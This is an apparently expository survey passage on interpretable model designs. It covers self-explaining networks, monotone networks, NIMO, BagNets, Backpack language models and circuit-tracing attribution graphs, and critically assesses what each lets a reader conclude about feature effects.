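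The restriction fails when one number per mutation is not enough. For two proteins that bind to each other directly, the model explained 93% of the variance in binding, but most of that variance was additive. When fitted to the interactions alone, the model made predictions that had a correlation of only 0.22 with the measured values. A model can therefore predict the output as a whole accurately and still predict the interactions poorly, which are the part that a learned readout is supposed to add.

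A surface is also readable only with two coordinates, or perhaps three. With more, a modeller could still make the direction of each feature's effect predictable by requiring every coordinate of its hidden vector to increase with the feature, and the readout to increase with every coordinate.

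## Letting the weight of a feature depend on the other features

A model can also give up separability and try to keep part of predictability instead. The rent formula with an interaction, 200 + 12 × area − 5 × minutes − 0.1 × area × minutes, is equal to

200 + (12 − 0.1 × minutes) × area − 5 × minutes.

This looks like a linear model whose weight on area depends on the distance. A neural network can compute such weights for every case, giving the reader a list that resembles a linear model's weights. How the modeller constrains the network determines what the reader can conclude from the list.

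### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola build their self-explaining neural network (SENN) by generalising a linear model in steps. First, a network computes the weights θ(x) from the input. They concede that without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. Next, they replace the raw features with a few concepts h(x), such as the strokes in a handwritten digit:

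f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Finally, they allow a more general function g to combine the products θᵢhᵢ. A self-explaining model has to meet five conditions:

1. g is monotone and additive, so the products do not interact with one another in it.
2. Raising any product never lowers the output.
3. The weights change slowly compared with the concepts. Near any input x₀, there is a constant L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.
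4. Each concept is an interpretable representation of the input.
5. The number of concepts, k, is small.

A plain sum satisfies the first two conditions, and the last two depend on the application. For tables, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the features themselves as concepts. For images, the network learns the concepts. A second network is trained to reconstruct the image from them, a penalty keeps them sparse, and the training images that activate a concept most strongly describe it.

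### Many sets of weights for one function

These conditions don't determine the weights. With raw features and a plain sum, a SENN can write x₁ × x₂ in several ways. Here they are for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where the output is 6:

| How the model divides the product | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| All to x₁ | 3 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| All to x₂ | 0 and 2 | 0 and 6 |
| Evenly | 1.5 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

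All three versions make the same predictions for every input and satisfy the third condition with L = 1. Someone who sees only the first would conclude that x₂ doesn't matter. None of the versions shows both true slopes (the change in the output per unit of a small change in each feature), which are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

To make the weights behave like slopes, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty to the training objective:

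λ × ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

∇f(x) contains the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs, J(x) contains the slopes of the concepts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With raw features, J drops out and the penalty is the distance between the weights and the true slopes. In the example, the penalty is 2 for the first version, 3 for the second and about 1.8 for the even split. It can't be zero, because that would require weights of 3 and 2, and their contributions of 6 and 6 would add up to twice the output.

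The same conflict arises for most functions with interactions. If the weights equal the slopes everywhere and there is no offset, then f(x) = x · ∇f(x). Now multiply all the features by a positive number t. The derivative of f(tx)/t with respect to t is

[tx · ∇f(tx) − f(tx)] / t² = 0,

so f(tx) = t × f(x), and doubling every feature doubles the output. Some functions with interactions scale in this way, such as √(x₁x₂) for positive inputs. But its slopes have no limit near zero. If f is smooth at zero, its slope there in the direction x is the limit of f(tx)/t, which is f(x) itself. For a smooth function this slope is ∇f(0) · x, so f is linear. A constant offset changes nothing except the constant.

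The penalty therefore pulls a SENN on raw features towards a linear model. An offset that varies with the input would remove the conflict, because the weights of any smooth function could then equal its slopes. For x₁ × x₂ at the same point, the weights would be 3 and 2 and the offset −6. The paper mentions an offset function but leaves it out of its formulas. The drawback of including it is that part of each prediction then belongs to no feature.

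### Accuracy and stability of the weights

On handwritten digits, a SENN classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. On data about reoffending, its accuracy was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were surprised that a moderate penalty often improved accuracy on tabular data, and they attribute this to the general benefit of regularisation. A more specific reason may be that the penalty pulls the SENN towards a linear model, and linear models do well on such data.

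Nguyen and colleagues compared a SENN with other models when they evaluated FLAN, the network that sums one hidden vector per feature. The SENN's AUC for predicting heart disease was 0.881, only slightly above logistic regression's and well below a plain network's. Its AUC for predicting high incomes was 0.865, below both.

Nguyen and colleagues object that a SENN is additive only in its last layer. The network computes both the concepts and their weights from the whole input, so they say the model is no longer interpretable in terms of the original features. This is correct for images. A user who learns that a concept counted in favour of the digit 7 can't infer what changing one patch of the image would do, because the patch may affect every concept and every weight. In tables, the concepts are the features themselves, so the objection applies only to the weights.

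Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also measured how much the weights change between similar inputs, relative to the change in the concepts. SENN's explanations were consistently more stable than those from standard methods that explain a network after training. Without the penalty, its explanations for slightly altered digits sometimes contradicted one another. But a stable weight can still give the wrong slope, as the constant zero weight on x₂ does in the example above.

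The concepts were less stable than the weights. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) altered images of digits so that the predicted digit stayed the same but the concept values moved towards those of another digit. A slightly altered 9 received concept values close to those of a 2, while its weights stayed mostly the same. Across the test set, an altered image and an image of a different digit often had closer concept values than two images of the same digit normally do.

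The third condition allows this because it limits how fast the weights change relative to the concepts but doesn't limit the concepts themselves. Zheng and colleagues also attacked a model with constant weights, which meets the condition perfectly, and made its explanations point to the wrong digits. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) proposes training such models on altered inputs as a defence.

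### Fitting a linear model for each case

Several later models for tables keep the raw features and compute a linear model for each case. *LocalGLMnet* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2021) does this with generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another model. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) adds a regulariser that aligns these weights with local variation in the data. The model needs this regulariser for the same reason that SENN needs its penalty.

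*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) obtains the weights by regression instead. Its model, TICL³, first fits one linear model to the whole dataset. For each new case, it uses a pretrained tabular network to find the 400 most similar training cases, then fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. Because the penalised fit has a definite solution, the weights are less arbitrary than in an unconstrained SENN.

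On a benchmark of 69 classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training cases each, TICL³ had an average accuracy of 85.6%. Explainable boosting machines reached 84.0%, logistic regression 76.4%, and the pretrained network 87.2%. Most of the gain over a linear model comes from the local corrections to the shared model. On ten of the datasets, these corrections raised accuracy from 76.1% to 89.9%.

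The weights still don't give the effect of changing a feature, because the change can alter which training cases count as similar, and therefore all the weights. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a weight of zero may still influence the prediction in this way, and that a small change in a case can shift its explanation substantially. In a faster variant, every weight for the predicted class was zero in 43.8% of the real cases tested, so all the information about those cases entered through the choice of local models.

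Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the largest weights identify the features that matter, using artificial data for which they knew the correct features. On a scale from 0 to 1, TICL³ averaged 0.54, better than the other interpretable models. LIME, which explains a trained model by fitting a linear approximation around one case, averaged about 0.71 when applied to the pretrained network. They don't regard LIME as a direct competitor, because its weights make no predictions. But someone who wants to know which features matter may care more about LIME's higher score.

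### MonoNet fixes the direction of an effect

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, give up on local weights and guarantee only a direction. Their network begins with ordinary layers that lead to a small layer of units for people to interpret. Every later layer computes

σ(e^W × h + b),

where h contains the values from the previous layer, W and b are learned numbers, and σ is a function that never decreases. Since e^W is always positive, raising a unit can never lower anything after it. To allow negative effects, the model multiplies each unit i by a learned number αᵢ and each output j by a learned number βⱼ. If αᵢβⱼ is positive, unit i raises output j in every case, and if it is negative, unit i lowers output j in every case.

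This guarantee doesn't cover how much each unit raises the output. For example, a network can compute the product x₁ × x₂ of two positive features from the units ln x₁ and ln x₂, which a later layer adds with weights of 1 before applying the exponential function. Increasing either unit always raises the output, but the size of the increase depends on the other feature, and the two weights of 1 don't show this.

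If the features can be negative, raising x₁ lowers the product x₁x₂ whenever x₂ is below zero. A MonoNet can still compute the product from the units u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)² and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)², because x₁x₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/4. The output always rises with u₁ and falls with u₂, but the direction of x₁'s effect depends on x₂. The guarantee of monotonicity therefore applies to the units, not the inputs. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez acknowledge this and warn that changing the part of an image that a unit responds to would have unpredictable results.

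The guarantee also has limits when there are many classes. The paper says that each unit can have any direction for each output, but the signs come from the products αᵢβⱼ. If one unit raises the scores of both class A and class B, every other unit must either raise both or lower both. The direction is also fixed for a class's score but not necessarily for its probability, which can fall when the unit raises other classes' scores more.

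Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023) overlook this in the journal version, *MonoNet*, when they read a positive sign as a higher chance of predicting a cell type. They also treat the size of 1/(αᵢβⱼ) as a measure of strength. But the slope is αᵢβⱼ times a positive factor that varies from case to case, so only the sign of 1/(αᵢβⱼ) is informative.

### MonoNet's results and the naming of units

MonoNet was compared with a decision tree and a simple points system on five tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. It was more accurate than both on three datasets and less accurate than the better of them on the other two. Another dataset describes 81,075 immune cells of 20 types by the amounts of 13 surface markers. MonoNet classified 90.2% of the test cells correctly, compared with 88.9% for a tree at most five levels deep and 99.6% for an unrestricted tree with 17 levels. MonoNet scored below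 a standard image network on each of six collections of small medical images, with gaps ranging from 0.2 percentage points for skin lesions to 14 for organs.

A user also has to work out what each unit means. In the 2019 paper, the researchers ranked people in a census dataset by the value of one unit. The highest-ranked were mostly women who had never married, and the lowest-ranked were mostly married men. A higher value of this unit lowered the predicted chance of a high income. The ranking describes the two ends of the scale, but it doesn't show what the unit does in between or which of the correlated features determines its value.

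The 2023 article used three methods to name the units in the cell model. One compared the markers of the cells with the highest and lowest values, another used Shapley values, and the third searched for causal links. For one unit, the first two methods identified the same four markers as most important. The third identified three markers, only two of which were among those four. Although the direction of a unit's effect on the output is known exactly, the meaning of the unit is an approximation, and a statement about a marker's effect is only as reliable as that approximation.

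### Monotone networks on named inputs

A modeller can avoid the naming problem by applying the constraint to the inputs themselves, if the direction of their effects is known in advance. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) compared such networks on five datasets. Only some features had a required direction, for example three of seven in a model of cars' fuel economy and eight of 280 in a model of responses to blog posts.

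Modellers can enforce the direction of a feature's effect in two ways. They can add a training penalty on slopes with the wrong sign, which is easy but usually covers only the training data, so violations can remain elsewhere. They can also restrict the weights, which guarantees the direction for every input but can rule out functions they need.

The most common unit in current networks, the ReLU, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs with positive weights can produce only convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. It therefore can't represent the product x₁ × x₂, which equals 3 at both (1, 3) and (3, 1) but 4 halfway between them. It also can't represent a risk that rises with age and then levels off.

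Older monotone networks used S-shaped units instead, which are harder to train and keep the output within fixed bounds. Sartor and colleagues prove that ReLUs are enough if the weights are negative rather than positive. An even number of negative layers still gives a rising function, because each layer reverses the direction and pairs of reversals cancel. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises up to x = 1 and then stays flat. With four layers, such a network can approximate any monotone function.

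Their final design lets each weight have either sign and chooses the unit to match:

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Both parts rise with x. On the fuel data, the mean squared error was 7.34, compared with 10.31 for a network with positive weights and S-shaped units. On heart disease data the accuracies were 94% and 89%, but on the other three datasets the two networks were almost equal. Guaranteeing the direction of a few effects therefore needn't cost much accuracy when the assumed directions are right.

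### NIMO keeps the effect at the average case

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, keep one fixed coefficient per feature and let a network correct it for each case:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ βⱼ xⱼ (1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), with gⱼ(0) = 0.

Every feature is first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correction gⱼ depends on all the features except xⱼ. When those features are all at their averages, gⱼ is zero and the other terms of the sum vanish, so the model reduces to β₀ + βⱼxⱼ. The coefficient βⱼ is therefore exactly the effect of raising feature j by one standard deviation in an otherwise average case, and larger changes have proportionally larger effects.

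Away from the average case, the corrected coefficients have the same ambiguity as SENN's weights. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has two NIMO forms:

x₁(1 + x₂) + x₂

x₁ + x₂(1 + x₁)

β₁ and β₂ are 1 in both. For a case with both features at 1, the upper form gives corrected coefficients of 2 and 1, and the lower form gives 1 and 2. In fact, raising either feature by 1 adds 2 to the output. A change in one feature also alters the corrections on the others, and the feature's own coefficient leaves this out.

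Xu and colleagues describe the coefficients as population-level effects and say that NIMO keeps the full interpretability of a linear model. Both claims are too strong. In x₁(1 + x₂²), x₁ has a coefficient of 1, but if the features are independent, its average effect is 2, because x₂² averages 1.

Their introductory example shows a bigger gap. Its first term is 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)), so β₁ is 3. But the corrected coefficient is above 5.8 whenever x₂ exceeds 0.2 and below 0.2 whenever x₂ is under −0.2, so the value 3 describes only a narrow range in between. With yes-or-no features, the average case may not exist, since each person either smokes or doesn't, even if the average is 40%. A coefficient can also have the opposite sign from its β, because a correction below −1 reverses it.

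### Training and results of NIMO

Training the coefficients and the network together in small steps works poorly, so Xu and colleagues alternate between them. They hold the network's corrections fixed, multiply each feature value by 1 + gⱼ, and solve for the coefficients with the standard ridge regression formula. Then they adjust the network by one small step and solve for the coefficients again. They also give each coefficient its own penalty and update these penalties during training, which sets many coefficients to zero, as the lasso does. They add a further penalty and noise to limit the network's use of unnecessary features.

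| Test error (mean squared) | Linear data, 10 features | Introductory example, 3 features | Nonlinear data, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.010 | 18.98 | 13.12 |
| Ordinary network | 0.939 | 0.446 | 13.72 |
| LassoNet, another hybrid model | 0.015 | 0.628 | 1.342 |
| NIMO | 0.048 | 0.166 | 0.334 |

Each model had only 200 training cases. Xu and colleagues generated the nonlinear data from formulas of the same form as NIMO, which makes NIMO's large advantage on that data less impressive. On real data from 442 diabetes patients, NIMO, the lasso and the networks were about equally accurate. On data from 506 Boston housing districts, NIMO clearly beat the lasso and matched an ordinary network.

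The form also excludes some simple curves. Since gⱼ can't depend on xⱼ, each feature has a straight-line effect when the others are at their averages. NIMO could not represent the age curve in the pneumonia model, which is flat up to 50 and then climbs, unless the modeller added a transformed version of age as another feature.

*LiD-GLM* (2026) instead limits how steeply the network's output can change. In a model of cars, the linear coefficients stayed fairly close to those of an ordinary linear model, even though training could have changed them. This similarity makes the coefficients look familiar, but it isn't enough to show that they give each feature's effect in the combined model.

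### What a reader can conclude about one flat

Suppose each kind of model has learned the rent formula perfectly, the average flat is 40 minutes from the centre, and no flat is more than two hours away. A tenant asks how much ten extra square metres would add to the rent of a flat 60 minutes from the centre. The true answer is 60 euros.

| Model | What the reader learns about area | Where it holds | Answer for this flat |
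|---|---|---|---|
| SENN with a varying offset and weights equal to the slopes | 6 euros per square metre | For small changes to this flat | 60 euros |
| Monotone network with area as an input | More area never lowers the rent | For every flat | Up, by an unknown amount |
| NIMO, converted back to square metres | 8 euros per square metre | For flats at the average distance | 80 euros, which is wrong here |

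The local slope gives the right amount only because rent rises linearly with area at any fixed distance. If the relationship were curved, the slope would give the wrong amount for large changes in area. With a MonoNet that has learned units, someone would have to work out how area affects each unit before the tenant could get an answer.

None of the papers on SENN, MonoNet and NIMO tested whether people draw the right conclusions. The most likely mistake is to apply one case's weights to every case, as people do with a linear model. The what-if task would reveal this mistake if participants saw the weights for one flat and answered questions about another.

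## Choosing what counts as a feature in images, text and language models

The models described so far are given features that people already understand. A tenant knows what floor area is, so they can understand an effect per square metre. Images and text don't come with such features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Even if raising one pixel's green value always added 0.002 to the score for "flamingo", nobody could use that fact. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token such as "bank" has no fixed effect because its meaning depends on the rest of the sentence.

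*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) attributes the difference to the structure of the data. Each column of a table is a separate variable, and swapping two columns loses no information. Pixels and words have an order and neighbours that a model can use, so treating them separately loses more information than treating the columns of a table separately.

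Separability is useful only if the features are larger units than pixels or tokens, such as patches of an image, senses of a word, or units that a network has learned. FLAN, the network that sums one hidden vector per feature, used patches and words as its features, but they could still interact in its readout network. Larger units also have to be computed from the pixels or tokens, and the function that computes them may be unreadable even if everything after it is a plain sum.

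### Adding up evidence from image patches

Before deep learning, many image classifiers matched each small part of a picture to an entry in a fixed list of "visual words" and classified the picture by how often each word appeared, ignoring where the parts were. These bag-of-features models had the right class among their top five predictions for up to 75% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

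Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, rebuilt the idea with a neural network. Their BagNet works in four steps:

1. A network turns each square patch of the image into 2,048 numbers. It is a version of ResNet-50, a common image network, altered so that it can't see beyond the patch.
2. A linear classifier turns these numbers into a score for every class, which is the patch's evidence for that class.
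3. The model averages the evidence over all patches.
4. A fixed function converts the averages to probabilities.

Up to the third step, this is an additive model in which every patch has the same shape function. The right class was among the top five for 80.5% of images with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, and for 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels. VGG-16, an ordinary network that processes the image as a whole, scored 90.1%, and deeper networks were more accurate. BagNets were also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

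Suppose someone paints over the front wheel of a bicycle in a photo, or the saddle, or both. If the two places are more than a patch width apart, the averaged evidence S for any class satisfies

S(neither) − S(wheel) − S(saddle) + S(both) = 0.

The mixed difference for distant parts of the image is zero, so they don't interact. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of only five unconnected wheels would therefore contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photo of a bicycle. The model can't check whether the wheels belong to a frame.

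The condition on distance matters because the patches overlap. Painting over the wheel changes every patch that touches it, and a user can't change one patch without changing its neighbours. The rent model had the same problem when area × minutes became a feature. A user can treat changes to different regions as separable if the regions are far enough apart. Within a patch, pixels can interact in any way the network has learned.

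BagNets are more separable than predictable. A heat map shows how much each patch contributes to the current decision, but nobody can draw the shape function, because its input is a patch of 33 × 33 × 3 = 3,267 numbers. The user has to run the model to find out what new content in a patch would do. Brendel and Bethge are careful to use the word "interpretability" only for how the model combines evidence from patches into a decision.

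A user can still learn rules of thumb by looking at the patches with the most evidence for a class. BagNets recognise the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognise book jackets by the text on them, so text on a T-shirt or a website also counts as evidence for a book jacket. In one photo of a cleaver, pieces of green cucumber led the model to answer "Granny Smith", and the most influential patches look like the edge of an apple. A person who had seen these examples could probably predict that adding lettering to a photo raises the score for "book jacket", but the paper doesn't test this with a user study.

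How strongly a patch favours a class matters surprisingly little. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's evidence for a class with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. With suitable thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within three to four percentage points of the original. A user could therefore approximate the model's decision by counting the patches that favour each class, which is much easier than adding up hundreds of different amounts.

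### Interactions between parts of an image in ordinary networks

The same paper tested how far ordinary image networks are from being additive. The researchers divided images into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with the patch's average colour, first one at a time and then all together. These patches cover about a quarter of the image. In an additive model, the score changes from replacing each patch alone would add up to the score change from replacing them all.

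For VGG-16, the sum of the separate changes correlated well with the joint change once the patches were larger than about 30 pixels, so distant parts of the image interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. But correlation is a lenient measure of additivity because it ignores scale. If hiding all the patches together always had half the summed effect of hiding each one separately, the correlation would be perfect even though the effects didn't add up. Measuring the share of variance that comes from interactions would have been a stricter test.

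Other results in the paper suggest that ordinary networks of that period relied heavily on local evidence. When the researchers scrambled images to destroy overall shapes but keep local textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images hard to recognise. The researchers also used BagNet heat maps to choose 100 small squares to hide in each image, about 13% of its area. Hiding them reduced ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to between 0.26 and 0.29. Hiding squares chosen with four standard methods that compute importance from ResNet-50 itself reduced it only to between 0.38 and 0.55. An additive model can therefore help locate what a less readable model depends on, without access to that model's internals.

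*CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) makes a different criticism of BagNets, that it's unclear which label the model assigns to any single patch, because training compares only the aggregated score with the image's label. The paper instead trains standard networks to classify each patch on its own, which gives each patch's score a clearer meaning. It also argues that networks with ordinary training learn patch labels implicitly, so a user could get similar heat maps with no loss of accuracy. However, an ordinary network doesn't compute its answer by adding up patch scores, so its heat map isn't guaranteed to be exact, as a BagNet's is.

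### Fixed senses for each word

Words are a more natural unit than patches, but their meaning varies with context. Backpacks, a type of language model from 2023, handle this by giving each word several sense vectors that are the same in every text. When the model predicts the next word, it adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, with weights that depend on the text. Each sense vector corresponds to a fixed list of scores for possible next words, so the score of a candidate w is

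score(w) = Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼₖ(text) × sⱼₖ(w).

Here sⱼₖ(w) is the score that sense k of word j gives to w, and αⱼₖ is its weight, which is never negative. A fixed function then converts the scores of all candidates to probabilities.

In an invented example, one sense of "bank" gives "loan" a score of 4. This sense has a weight of 0.5 in a text about mortgages, so it adds 2 to the score of "loan", but in a text about fishing its weight is 0.1 and it adds 0.4. The score is linear in the senses, but the effect of the word "bank" is not separable, because the weights are a complicated function of the whole text. Replacing one word can change the weights of the senses of all the other words. The sense vectors alone therefore can't predict how an edit will affect the next word, for the same reason that the weights of a self-explaining network don't give the effect of changing a feature.

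Editing the model is more predictable than editing the text. Suppose a developer lowers this sense's score for "loan" from 4 to 1 and leaves the weights as they were. The total score of "loan" falls by 1.5 in the mortgage text and by 0.3 in the fishing text. Because the weights are never negative, the developer knows in advance that the edit can't raise the total in any text, though the size of the drop depends on the weight. The effects of two such edits add up. These guarantees cover only the next word, because once the model has written a different word, that word becomes part of the text and changes the weights from then on.

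*Backpack Language Models* uses such edits to make generated text lean towards a chosen topic. It also traces a source of gender bias to one sense vector and suppresses that sense everywhere. The second edit resembles the repair of the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the prediction loss of GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model with 124 million. The constrained model therefore needed 37% more parameters to predict equally well. On tests of word similarity, its sense vectors did better than the word vectors of an ordinary model with 6 billion parameters. Current open models are more than a hundred times larger than this Backpack, so the comparison with GPT-2 is little evidence of how the constraint would affect models of that size.

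The same kind of sum could use named concepts, such as "legal" or "sarcastic", instead of learned senses. If the score of each next word is a weighted sum of concept values, a person can set one concept by hand, hold the others fixed, and calculate exactly how the scores change. But a network has to compute the concept values from the whole text, so rewriting a sentence may change many of them at once. A list of named concepts will also rarely cover everything a language model needs. If the model includes an unnamed part to cover the rest, its developers have to report how much of each prediction comes from that part, as with the black-box remainder in partially interpretable models.

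### Making effects linear for one text

Most language models are not built with readable parts, so researchers look for units inside the trained network. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens, and weights called the attention pattern set how much they copy from each. Layers called MLPs then process each token's list separately. Their hidden units are the model's neurons.

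In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the neurons with a larger set of learned units. They train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs while keeping most of its units at zero on any input. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million units, of which around a hundred are active at each token. Researchers name the units by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they make the model more likely to produce. One unit might respond to the word "digital", and another might make the answer "basketball" more likely.

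A transcoder only approximates the MLPs it replaces. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the model's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, and so left out many of the easiest cases.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact version:

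1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the numbers by which it rescales its lists (the normalisation).
2. They hold all of these fixed at the recorded values.
3. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants, so that the new model reproduces every output of the original on this prompt.

The remaining connections between units are linear. The total input to unit t is

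input to t = Σₛ aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier unit s and wₛₜ is a fixed weight for this prompt. The sum also includes contributions from the tokens themselves and from the error terms. An attribution graph shows the units as points and the products aₛ × wₛₜ as arrows between them.

Each arrow is a contribution in the sense used for linear models, and the contributions add up exactly to the unit's input. But a unit passes on its input only if that input exceeds a threshold. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that reads both images and text. It freezes these thresholds as well, which makes the whole model linear around the given input. The linear description holds only for that input, like the slope of a curve at one point.

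Freezing the attention patterns leaves out part of the effect. Suppose a token copies from two earlier tokens, with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and values 5 and 10. It receives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the first value rises to 6 and the weights stay fixed, it receives 6.8. But if the change also shifts the weights to 0.5 each, it receives 8. The arrow in the graph would show an effect of 0.8 per unit, while the true change is 2. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects are exact but don't include a unit's influence on attention patterns.

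In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model completed the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost nothing from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects which parts of the text the model attends to, which their graphs can't show. A reader could therefore be wrong to conclude from the graph that the word has no effect.

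### How well the graphs predict interventions

The adjusted model matches the original on its prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that both work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test this by changing the activations of some units in the original model, usually to the opposite of their normal values, and checking whether other units and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. This supports using the graphs to predict the direction of an effect, but much less so its size.

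Their study of addition shows the difference. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the units for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, as the graph implied. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the units for the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the calculation would fail, but not what the answer would be.

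It is also easier to pass these tests than to predict how the unmodified model will behave. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the tests can't reveal errors caused by freezing them. In the acronym study, they also chose the range of layers for each group of units where suppressing that group changed the output most.

The graphs are also hard to read because of their size, since even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the units while losing 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of units and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. The researchers then group similar units by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough. The simple diagrams they publish therefore depend partly on human judgement.

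### Effects that hold for every text

When one unit influences a later one directly, rather than through attention or other units, its contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight that is the same for all texts, as in a linear model. Reading these weights directly is still misleading, because with millions of units, many large weights connect pairs that are never active together and so have no effect. For a unit that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights connected it to units with no clear relation to games.

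Ameisen and colleagues address this by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two units are active together in real text. The resulting list for the games unit is much easier to understand. But the adjustment depends heavily on the texts used to compute it, and it handles negative effects poorly. The main effects in a functional ANOVA similarly depend on the data.

Additivity within each step also limits what a single unit can detect. Suppose a unit receives one contribution from each number in an addition problem, and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. The total is additive, so its mixed difference is zero:

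input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4).

If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must be too, so the unit also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. Therefore, no unit of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs intermediate units that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and the researchers found such units in the graph for 36 + 59. Interactions in these models therefore arise from thresholds, attention and normalisation, and a graph of linear effects must represent them as extra units.

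### Whether a neuron has one main job

Researchers turned to learned units because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Seet and colleagues still treat superposition as an expected result of training highly connected networks. If they are right, the effect of changing one neuron cannot be described briefly.

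In October 2026, Cammarata challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He re-examined the cat-and-car neuron, which he had helped make famous, and concluded that it detects V-shapes, which cat faces and car fronts share. He argues that most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's role spreads to related things during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

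Cammarata's estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as its two poles. About 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron can therefore have two jobs even if each pole has only one. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what one accepts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

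In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable figures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, have one main meaning. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the rise. Better tools and a different standard could both have contributed, but the two percentages don't show how much each did. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely.

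Asking whether a description predicts what the neuron does avoids part of this dispute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model then used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with any given neuron. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Feeding these predicted activations back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, at least where its activation was strong.

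Strong activations also affect the model's predictions most. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues still find that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Their judge was a model rather than a person, so the results show that short descriptions carry predictive information but leave open whether people can use them.

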